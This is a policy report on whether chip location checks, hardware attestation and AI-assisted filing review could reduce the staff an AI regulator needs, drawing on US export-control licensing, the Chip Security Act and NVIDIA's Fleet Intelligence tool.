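# Using chip-level checks and AI-assisted review to reduce the staff an AI regulator needs

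## What licensing and compute caps ask of a regulator's staff

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Training one of these models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Regulators measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. Governments have two strong tools for controlling the process. A licensing regime requires developers to get official permission before they train or deploy certain models. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation one training run, or one developer, may use.

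To enforce licensing or compute caps, a regulator's staff must find out who holds the chips and what they are used for, add up the computation, read what developers submit, and follow up on anything that looks wrong. They must then grant or refuse permission and justify any refusal to a judge. Supporters of technical verification hope that functions built into chips, together with AI systems that read documents, could take over enough of this work for a small agency to manage. How reasonable this hope is depends on the task and the legal rule that creates it.

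### What the law requires now

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed frontier AI laws that mostly require documents from developers, and none of these laws makes a developer ask permission to train a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three state laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

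According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California's SB 53 applies from 10^26 FLOP. Developers above that threshold with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting window to 72 hours. The EU's AI Act applies from 10^25 FLOP. Developers who sign its Code of Practice promise a first incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.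 The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

These FLOP figures are thresholds for filing paperwork, not caps. A developer may train at ten times the threshold as long as it files. The regulator therefore only needs to know that a run crossed the threshold, which is usually obvious for a very large run. To enforce a cap, it would need a compute total accurate enough to hold up in a dispute with a developer who claims to be just under the limit.

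Licensing does exist one step upstream, in the export of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides who may ship advanced AI chips to many foreign buyers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule BIS issued in November, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation that would have capped chip exports country by country but that BIS never enforced.

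So far, licensing of the models themselves has only been proposed in bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, comes closest. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) describes a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules and a model review process in place. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), developers would then need permits, and the head of the new agency would have complete access to their data centres and could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. If the agency set that threshold in FLOP, the pause would work much like a compute cap. An older Senate bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, sets a 10^26 threshold and calls for a plan to monitor hardware and cloud inputs continuously.

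Other bills would let officials stop a model but would not require a permit to train one. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was rewriting it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

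### Seven tasks

Enforcing a licence or a cap breaks down into seven tasks. The right-hand column names the tool most often proposed for each.

| Task | What staff must establish | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where chips are | Who holds each controlled chip, and in which country or building | Attestation with a location check |
| Knowing what they run | Whether a cluster is training a model, serving one to customers or doing unrelated work | Attestation of loaded software |
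| Totalling compute | Whether a run, or a developer's total, exceeds the limit | Compute accounting |
| Reviewing filings | Whether a safety framework, model report or incident report is complete, true and adequate | AI-assisted review |
| Investigating | What happened, who knew, and what evidence would prove it | AI search of records, in part |
| Deciding | Whether to grant, refuse, suspend or fine | Little beyond drafting help |
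| Defending decisions in court | That the law and the evidence support the decision | Little beyond drafting help |

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity, its firmware or the software loaded on it. A verifier (a person or a program) checks the signature and decides whether to accept the statement, but can do this only for chips that respond.

Compute accounting compares what a data centre's chips could have computed over a period with the uses its operator has declared and someone has verified. Any gap still needs an explanation. It may be idle time or an undeclared training run.

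In AI-assisted review, a language model compares a filing with the legal requirements and the developer's earlier filings, and flags omissions or contradictions. An official then decides what to do about them.

Export control shows roughly how this labour is divided in practice. In *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that four departments review licence applications and four investigate violations. Only Commerce checks end users and imposes administrative penalties, and only Justice prosecutes. A headcount for "the regulator" can therefore omit much of the work, because other departments' reviewers and prosecutors appear in other budgets.

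Better instruments for the tasks at the top of the table can also add work at the bottom, because a location check or an accounting gap produces an alert (an automated signal of a possible violation or fault) that someone has to resolve. The work at the bottom already occupies technical staff. Of the new posts BIS has requested for fiscal year 2027, 38 are for engineers who would both assess licence applications and testify as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

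Legislators can also shift work between tasks by how they write the regulator's powers. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft Anthropic has circulated in Congress that would instead make Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. Under that draft, every emergency would be a court case from the first day, so the agency would need lawyers and expert witnesses on call however good its sensors were.

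### Work removed, moved or multiplied

When someone claims that a tool "reduces staffing", it is worth asking what happened to the work.

Sometimes the work disappears altogether. The clearest example in chip exports came from a rule change that required no new technology. GAO describes a licence exception that lets qualifying exporters ship without notifying BIS, so staff have no application to read. A location check that made an overseas visit unnecessary would also remove work, provided that officers did not spend the saved day on false alerts.

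More often, the work moves outside the agency. Companies told GAO that they had hired new staff for due diligence and made more use of outside counsel to interpret the chip rules. The November 2026 rule adds to their work by requiring data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Powers (2026) adds in *Mind the Gap* that the bureau is engaging less with industry while it concentrates on enforcement, which leaves firms with more to work out alone. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with Commerce would assess the models, and developers could pay those evaluators. Attestation would pass part of the job to chip makers, who build the keys and the firmware. In each case, the agency's payroll may shrink while the total labour stays the same or grows, and the agency must also check the people who now do the work.

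Review software can also let the same staff cover more without saving anyone time. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has an IT system that lets him review and block nearly any licence, according to several people quoted in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. His predecessors rarely looked at individual applications, of which the bureau handles more than a hundred a day. The software made it practical for one official to look at them all, which added a step. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog.

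Letting the same staff cover more is valuable, especially where an agency is missing violations, but it does not justify a smaller budget. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for 370 more enforcement posts. In such an office, investigators spend the time a tool saves on the leads still waiting.

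### A licensing agency short of people

BIS is the closest thing to a working AI licensing agency, and people usually cite its recent record to argue for both more staff and better tools. Three figures near 20 percent circulate about its staffing, each covering a different group of employees. Transport Topics reports turnover of nearly 20 percent among rulemaking and licensing staff. It also cites the Office of Personnel Management as saying that the whole bureau has shrunk by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024, which implies a drop from roughly 530 to 430. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) also gives about 20 percent, but for the entire Department of Commerce.

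Over the same period, the average processing time for licences rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which takes the figures from the bureau's reports to Congress. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data that their trade association gave Bloomberg. The legal limit is 90 days, after which BIS must refer an application to the President. These averages may understate delays, because an undecided application has no processing time yet, and the Senate letter cites reports of applications held indefinitely. BIS also processed fewer applications, with nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023 and about 30,500 in calendar 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*.

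The loss of a fifth of the staff probably explains part of the one-fifth fall in licences processed, since at least 15 licensing officers left, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licences. But officials also suspended licence processing for months in early 2025, and the government shut down for 43 days. Applications fell by 15 percent between 2024 and 2025, if the person familiar with the bureau's operations is right. Some of the delay is also deliberate. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that before the current administration "licenses were being rubber-stamped", and on that view slower review is an improvement.

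AI may not be able to restore the 38-day average, because much of the time a licence takes is spent waiting. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that other agencies have 30 days to give a recommendation, and that disagreements go up through two further committees. A program that halved an officer's reading time would not shorten those steps or the wait for a political appointee to act on an application.

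Tools look more promising for overseas checks, where the shortage is of staff. In an end-use check, an Export Control Officer visits a foreign buyer to confirm that the buyer is genuine and is using the goods as the licence requires. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in fiscal 2025, and its own officers abroad did about 88 percent of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision, or about one for every 560 applications the bureau processed.

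Sources differ on how many officers did this. Kessler put the number at 12 in June 2025, when he was asking for 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The request for fiscal 2027 would raise it from 25 to more than 65 (Mondaq, *More Guards, No Guides*). But RedState, a partisan outlet summarising reporting by The Atlantic, put the bureau's special agents overseas at about a dozen in November 2026 (*New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The figure of 25 may include funded posts that had not yet been filled, but none of these sources confirms that. With 12 officers, the 2025 total comes to about 135 checks each, or one every day and a half in a 200-day working year. With 25, it is about 65 each, or one every three days. Either pace leaves little time to examine a data centre with thousands of chips.

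The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, aims to fill this gap. CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues for continuous monitoring in place of one-off checks. A chip could send a signed reply every day, whereas an officer might visit only once, but the reply would cover only part of what the officer checks. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* describes visits that also test the buyer's identity and whether it has kept to the licence conditions. A location check would not detect that a chip in the right building was being rented to the wrong customer.

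The official number of posts also overstates how many people are available. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, and former officials told The Atlantic that three or four at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. The bureau also has no long-term estimate of how many people it needs, having made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Its officials blamed unpredictable funding. The fiscal 2027 request for 1,077 positions may be right, but the public argument for it lacks the calculation that would show this, the number of cases multiplied by the hours per case.

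### The pay gap

Funding posts would not by itself fill them with the right people. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the highest inspector salary is about a quarter of the lowest figure for the engineers. They point out that arms control recruits from fields with few private-sector alternatives, whereas an AI inspector is likely to be someone the inspected company would want to hire.

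The comparison is with the top of the AI labour market, but most of the seven tasks do not need people from that group. A lawyer can judge whether an incident report arrived on time, and a customs investigator can trace a crate of servers. The gap matters for a narrower set of jobs: telling a training run from ordinary customer traffic, judging whether a developer's account of its compute is plausible, and explaining both judgments to a court. An agency might need only a few dozen people for these jobs, but they would be the hardest to hire, and a tool that saves thousands of hours of routine reading does not supply them.

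## Checking where the chips are

Locating chips takes less of the scarce expertise than any other technical task on the list, and it has the tool closest to regular use. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, already has monitoring software running on customers' servers, and Congress may soon require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad.

Regulators need to check where chips are because smugglers get large numbers of the best US chips into China without an export licence. In October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes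 how a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is a chance to divert the chip.

Nobody knows how many chips take this route. Tavenner cites one estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, relays an earlier figure of about 140,000 for 2024 alone. That would be about 10 percent of China's capacity for training AI models, or as much as 40 percent on the highest estimates. The range is wide because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if investigators have found half of it, and ten times the known amount if they have found a tenth. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware, in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion is "a drop in the bucket", at less than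 half of one percent in recent court cases, but those cases leave out undetected smuggling.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Researchers call the leading proposal ping-based or delay-based location verification. It has five steps:

1. Someone enters each chip in a registry, with its identity, its owner and the place where it may operate.
2. A trusted server at a known location, known as a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. This is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
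3. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, measures how long the reply took, and converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. If that distance does not rule out a forbidden country, or no reply comes, someone finds out why.

The fourth step depends on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the measured delay includes the journey in both directions:

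maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of delay therefore adds at most 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. Suppose a licence lets a company run a chip in Singapore, where there is also a landmark server. If the reply takes 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km of the server. It cannot be in China, because the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away. If the reply takes 25 ms, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, which is far enough to reach Hainan and part of the mainland coast, or it could be in Singapore on a congested connection. The longest delay that still rules out China is a little under 20 ms.

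A fast reply proves that a chip is close to the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Smugglers can delay a reply, so a slow one proves very little. The system therefore needs landmark servers near the places where chips are allowed to operate. A server in California could never confirm that a chip is in Singapore, because a reply slow enough to have come from Singapore could also have come from China.

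Radio links can carry signals faster than fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, and a cautious regulator would use that speed. The 5 ms reply would then place the chip within 750 km of the landmark server, which still rules out China, but the cut-off would fall to about 13 ms. More chips would fail the test despite being where they should be, and the regulator would have to investigate them or pay for more landmark servers.

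The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, prefers this method to satellite positioning. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that delays are much harder to fake than GPS signals, and still precise enough for export control. News reports disagree about CSET's estimate of the best achievable accuracy. El Español gives about 20 km, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives about 20 miles, or 32 km. Either would be too imprecise to tell neighbouring data centres apart, but would usually be enough to tell one country from another. An exception is the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a chip licensed for one could be in the other and still pass the check.

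A regulator would need more precise information to enforce a compute cap than to enforce export controls. To count a developer's computation, it must know which chips are in which building and who controls them. A location check could show that a chip had not left the country, but the regulator would need site records or a visit to establish which building it was in and who controlled it.

### Visits, video and company paperwork

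Regulators already have other ways to find out where a chip is. The table compares what four methods require of an agency's staff.

| Method | Cost | Regulator's staff time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Servers, software and a registry, then very little per check | Little until a check fails | Chips that are switched on and connected; shows the country, but not the building or user |
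| Site visit | Travel and an inspector's time for every visit | The most of the four | Everything at the site, including chips in boxes, on the day of the visit |
| Remote video | Less than a visit | An inspector for the length of the call | Whatever the camera shows |
| Company certification | Mostly falls on the company | Reading and spot checks | Every chip the company chooses to declare |

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses these and similar methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software and GPS fell short on security. A dishonest operator could stage a video walkthrough or feed the inspector AI-generated footage, as Avellar explains in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

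Company certifications have the widest coverage on paper, but they are only as reliable as the count behind them. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore over suspected diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of its chips there. That count may have been correct on the day NVIDIA made it, but an outside regulator would still want a way to repeat it.

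To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find for the money. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not beat ping-based checks in any of them. This makes sense because an extra ping costs almost nothing, while an extra visit takes an officer's time. The result is good evidence for using pings to screen large numbers of chips, but weaker evidence for employing fewer inspectors, since CSET recommends keeping physical inspections to follow up on failed ping checks.

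IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is under a quarter of one percent of the $450 million that the administration requested for BIS for fiscal 2027 alone. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments may cover different things. A few servers and some software cost little, but a national programme also needs an accurate registry and people to follow up failed checks, so a regulator should not base its budget for the whole programme on the IAPS figure.

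A regulator that locates a chip in Malaysia needs the registry to tell whether the chip should be there. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs and for checking it, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Without it, the regulator could lose track of a chip each time someone resold it. But the registry's keeper would have to record every sale, move and replacement, and a late entry would make an honest owner look like a smuggler.

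CSET proposes that a BIS-certified third party run the servers, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar similarly favours methods that rely on private companies and do not need a large increase in government staff. She would use delay checks as a first screen, followed by video or site visits when something looks wrong. She also discusses independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. BIS would have to certify and supervise all these outside parties.

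### Chips that do not answer

A chip cannot reply to a server while it is in a warehouse, or when its owner has switched it off or disconnected it from the internet. Chips are easy to divert on their way to a buyer, but Avellar notes that delay checks give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. A smuggler also has no reason to connect a stolen chip to a system that would report it.

A chip's failure to respond is therefore suspicious, but it can have many innocent causes. A data centre may open late, a network may fail, or a secure site may keep its machines offline on purpose. If 1 percent of 100,000 registered chips failed to respond on a given day, the regulator would have 1,000 to account for, although one power cut might explain most of them. The regulator could set a date by which each new chip must respond from its registered site, and require owners to declare chips in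 storage or under repair. It could then concentrate on chips that missed the date without a declaration.

Supporters of location checks would use periodic audits for sites that stay offline. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, points to this option in the Chip Security Act. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in chip shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers fill part of the gap, but officers first have to choose which shipments to follow, and following all of them is expensive. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run, travelled with the chips and accounted for every sealed crate.

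Investigators can also look for traces that smuggled chips leave when used. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of NVIDIA's B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom because monitoring software on the machines was accessible from outside. US rules bar the export of these chips to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

A newer method examines the finished AI model. Before training starts, software sets the model's weights (its internal numbers) to pseudorandom values, and their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip. Will Depue, a US researcher, claims that traces of this arrangement can survive training. He found signs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation in six models from four Chinese companies, according to Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets*. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose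 developers had already disclosed their hardware. It needs no cooperation from the chip's owner, but it works only if the developer publishes the model's weights. It also can't show where the chips were, so the companies could have rented Blackwell chips in another country.

### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

A smuggler who wants a chip in China to pass as one in Singapore has two obvious options. The first is to put a computer in Singapore that forwards the server's challenge to China and relays the reply. This fails because the round trip to China adds a delay that the server can detect. The second is to extract the secret key from the chip and put it on the computer in Singapore. That computer could then sign every challenge within a few milliseconds, and the server would wrongly record the chip as being in Singapore.

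Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware instead. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and a suitable test can turn these into a fingerprint. A smuggler would find these differences much harder to copy than a key. El Español describes an experiment that used this method to produce unique identifiers for NVIDIA's H200 chips.

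In small-scale tests, Tee and Happel recognised previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. A national system would operate on a much larger scale. A method that was wrong once in a thousand times could easily look perfect in a small trial, yet it would produce 1,000 errors in every million checks. Some of those errors would lead to false accusations against honest owners, and others might let an impostor chip pass. For now, fingerprinting is a promising addition to keys, but a regulator should not plan its staffing around it.

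Stealing and using a key also takes work. For each chip, the smuggler must open the hardware, extract the key and keep an impostor running for as long as the checks continue. Avellar argues that a check can be worth having even if someone can evade it, provided evasion costs enough. CSET likewise expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

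### What NVIDIA's tool measures

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a location system in commercial use. NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of data centre chips. The customer installs a small program that sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors from its servers to NVIDIA's cloud service. Once a day, or on request, the service also checks each chip's cryptographic attestation to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. NVIDIA supports these checks only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service also works on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without them.

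How the software establishes location is less clear. NVIDIA's technical introduction explains how customers can group machines enrolled at the same site, but it does not describe a timing test. An NVIDIA official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A year later, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, relaying a report from The Register, listed network delay among the signed readings. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will verify location during audits. A regulator should ask NVIDIA how it will do this, because a customer can type in a false address, but a measured delay limits how far the claimed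 location can be from the real one.

In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement to neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes a press release saying they will use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". NVIDIA gave no start date. It will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, so it is not relying on software alone.

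Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre processors. NVIDIA also says it has "tens of millions" of processors in service in approved countries. If that means at least 20 million, the tool covers roughly half of one percent of them. The comparison is rough because many of those processors may be chips that no location rule would cover. The new requirement should raise the share, but it will do so first among established cloud companies that want to keep buying from NVIDIA. A shell company that bought servers through a reseller to ship them to China would be unlikely to install the software.

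BIS would not see the chips' locations in real time either. Tom's Hardware reports that, as of early November, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the tool. Someone at BIS would have to request the records, which would come from a company with an interest in the result, and compare them with the export licences.

### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that leaves the choice of method open. Under the bill's definition, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three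 methods: inspections of facilities, statements from companies, and ping-based checks. The Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism, using techniques that were feasible on the day the law passed. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

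The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for the last half century. Eastland described the required mechanism as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might be able to comply without any ping.

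Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that an operator that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. BIS could require surprise visits when it writes the rules, but they are harder to arrange and take more of an inspector's time.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The complaint about feasibility now looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America. But less than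 three weeks after his account appeared, NVIDIA announced that overseas neoclouds would have to use a tool that verifies location. The complaint that the requirements are untested is harder to dismiss while outsiders do not know how that tool works.

Another objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters can reply that a location check would still catch a chip that had left Singapore, which is the bill's purpose.

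Foreign buyers may worry that a chip that reports its location could also be shut down remotely. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, and NVIDIA says its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids such features, but the text it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms such as a kill switch or geofencing. This would stop Commerce from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it would not by itself stop a company from building one.

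CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Under this bill, that depends heavily on what Commerce chooses. CSET recommends letting companies pick their own methods during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones. This is a reasonable way to learn what works, but BIS staff would have to evaluate several systems at once, probably including some that later prove inadequate. A single ping-based system would be easier to supervise, although BIS would first have to certify its operator and settle the registry. Either way, the extra work would come before any savings, and much of it would fall on the bureau's depleted rulemaking and licensing staff.

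## Checking what the chips are running

To enforce a licence or a cap, a regulator has to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the simplest solution, which is to let inspectors read the code on the machines. But reading large amounts of unfamiliar code takes the kind of engineers regulators find hardest to hire, and developers would have to show those engineers their trade secrets. Attestation could give a regulator some of the same evidence without sending inspectors.

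### From a key in the chip to an approved report

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already runs daily attestations, but a regulator would need to extend the process to the software that runs on the chips. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sets out most of the sequence:

1. **A key fixed at manufacture.** The chip maker puts a unique secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for it. Anyone can then confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
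2. **Verified start-up.** When the chip powers on, it runs a small program from permanent memory. This program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. **Measurement.** The hardware computes a hash of each program as it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.
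4. **A fresh challenge.** As in a location check, the verifier sends a random number, so that the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
5. **A signed report.** The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the firmware versions and the random number.
6. **Comparison with approved values.** The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the measurements with a list of software it accepts.
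7. **Revocation.** If a key leaks or a firmware version turns out to be flawed, the verifier stops accepting it.

In the third step, the hardware combines the hashes into one running record:

new record = hash(old record + hash of the next program)

Software that loads later can add to this record but cannot restore an earlier value, so an operator who starts a forbidden program cannot erase the trace by loading an approved one afterwards.

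Computers can do nearly all of this, but people have to decide what the verifier should accept. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) divides a verifier's policy into endorsements (what the manufacturer vouches for), reference values (the expected measurements) and an appraisal policy (the rules for reaching a verdict). Somebody at the regulator, or at a company it trusts, must write all three and keep them current.

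Revoking trust in old firmware can create a lot of work at once. Gloria Z argues that a verifier should treat old firmware as insecure as soon as the manufacturer patches a flaw in it. A regulator that followed this advice strictly would get an alert from every chip still waiting for the update, possibly tens of thousands in one morning. Regulators would probably set a deadline for the update instead and accept weaker evidence until then.

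Attestation is more useful when combined with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. In data centres this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. A regulator could check which software is running inside one without seeing the developer's model or its users' conversations. AI work also needs GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own key and produces its own report, which software on the server's main processor can collect and attach.

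### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that a genuine chip with known firmware started a particular piece of software, but it doesn't show what that software does. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, points out that a hash only becomes meaningful once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. Publishing every hash in a permanent log makes it hard for an operator to introduce a malicious version unnoticed, but it doesn't mean anyone has read the code. An auditor must also confirm that the developer built the running program from the code under review. This is easiest if the auditor can repeat the build and get an identical file, which Gloria Z says is not yet normal practice.

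Measurements can also miss things that change how a program behaves. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which Trail of Bits, a security company, found that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities. An operator can change a setting that isn't measured without changing the hash. Software can also change after it starts, unless its designers have prevented this.

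A more basic problem for a regulator enforcing a compute cap is that permitted and prohibited training can use the same program. A developer might train a small model legally, then begin an illegal run with identical software. The two runs would differ in the size of the model, the amount of data, the number of chips and how long the chips run. The measured software would have to record these facts reliably, or the regulator would need to get them some other way.

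Attestation is better at confirming that a machine runs only software from an approved list. A developer could declare that one data centre only serves finished models to customers, and the verifier could flag any machine there that started other software. However, someone has to approve every new version. A developer with ten approved programs that updated each once a fortnight would submit 260 versions a year. Automatically comparing each version with the last could reduce how much reviewers have to read, but even a small change to the code can matter a great deal.

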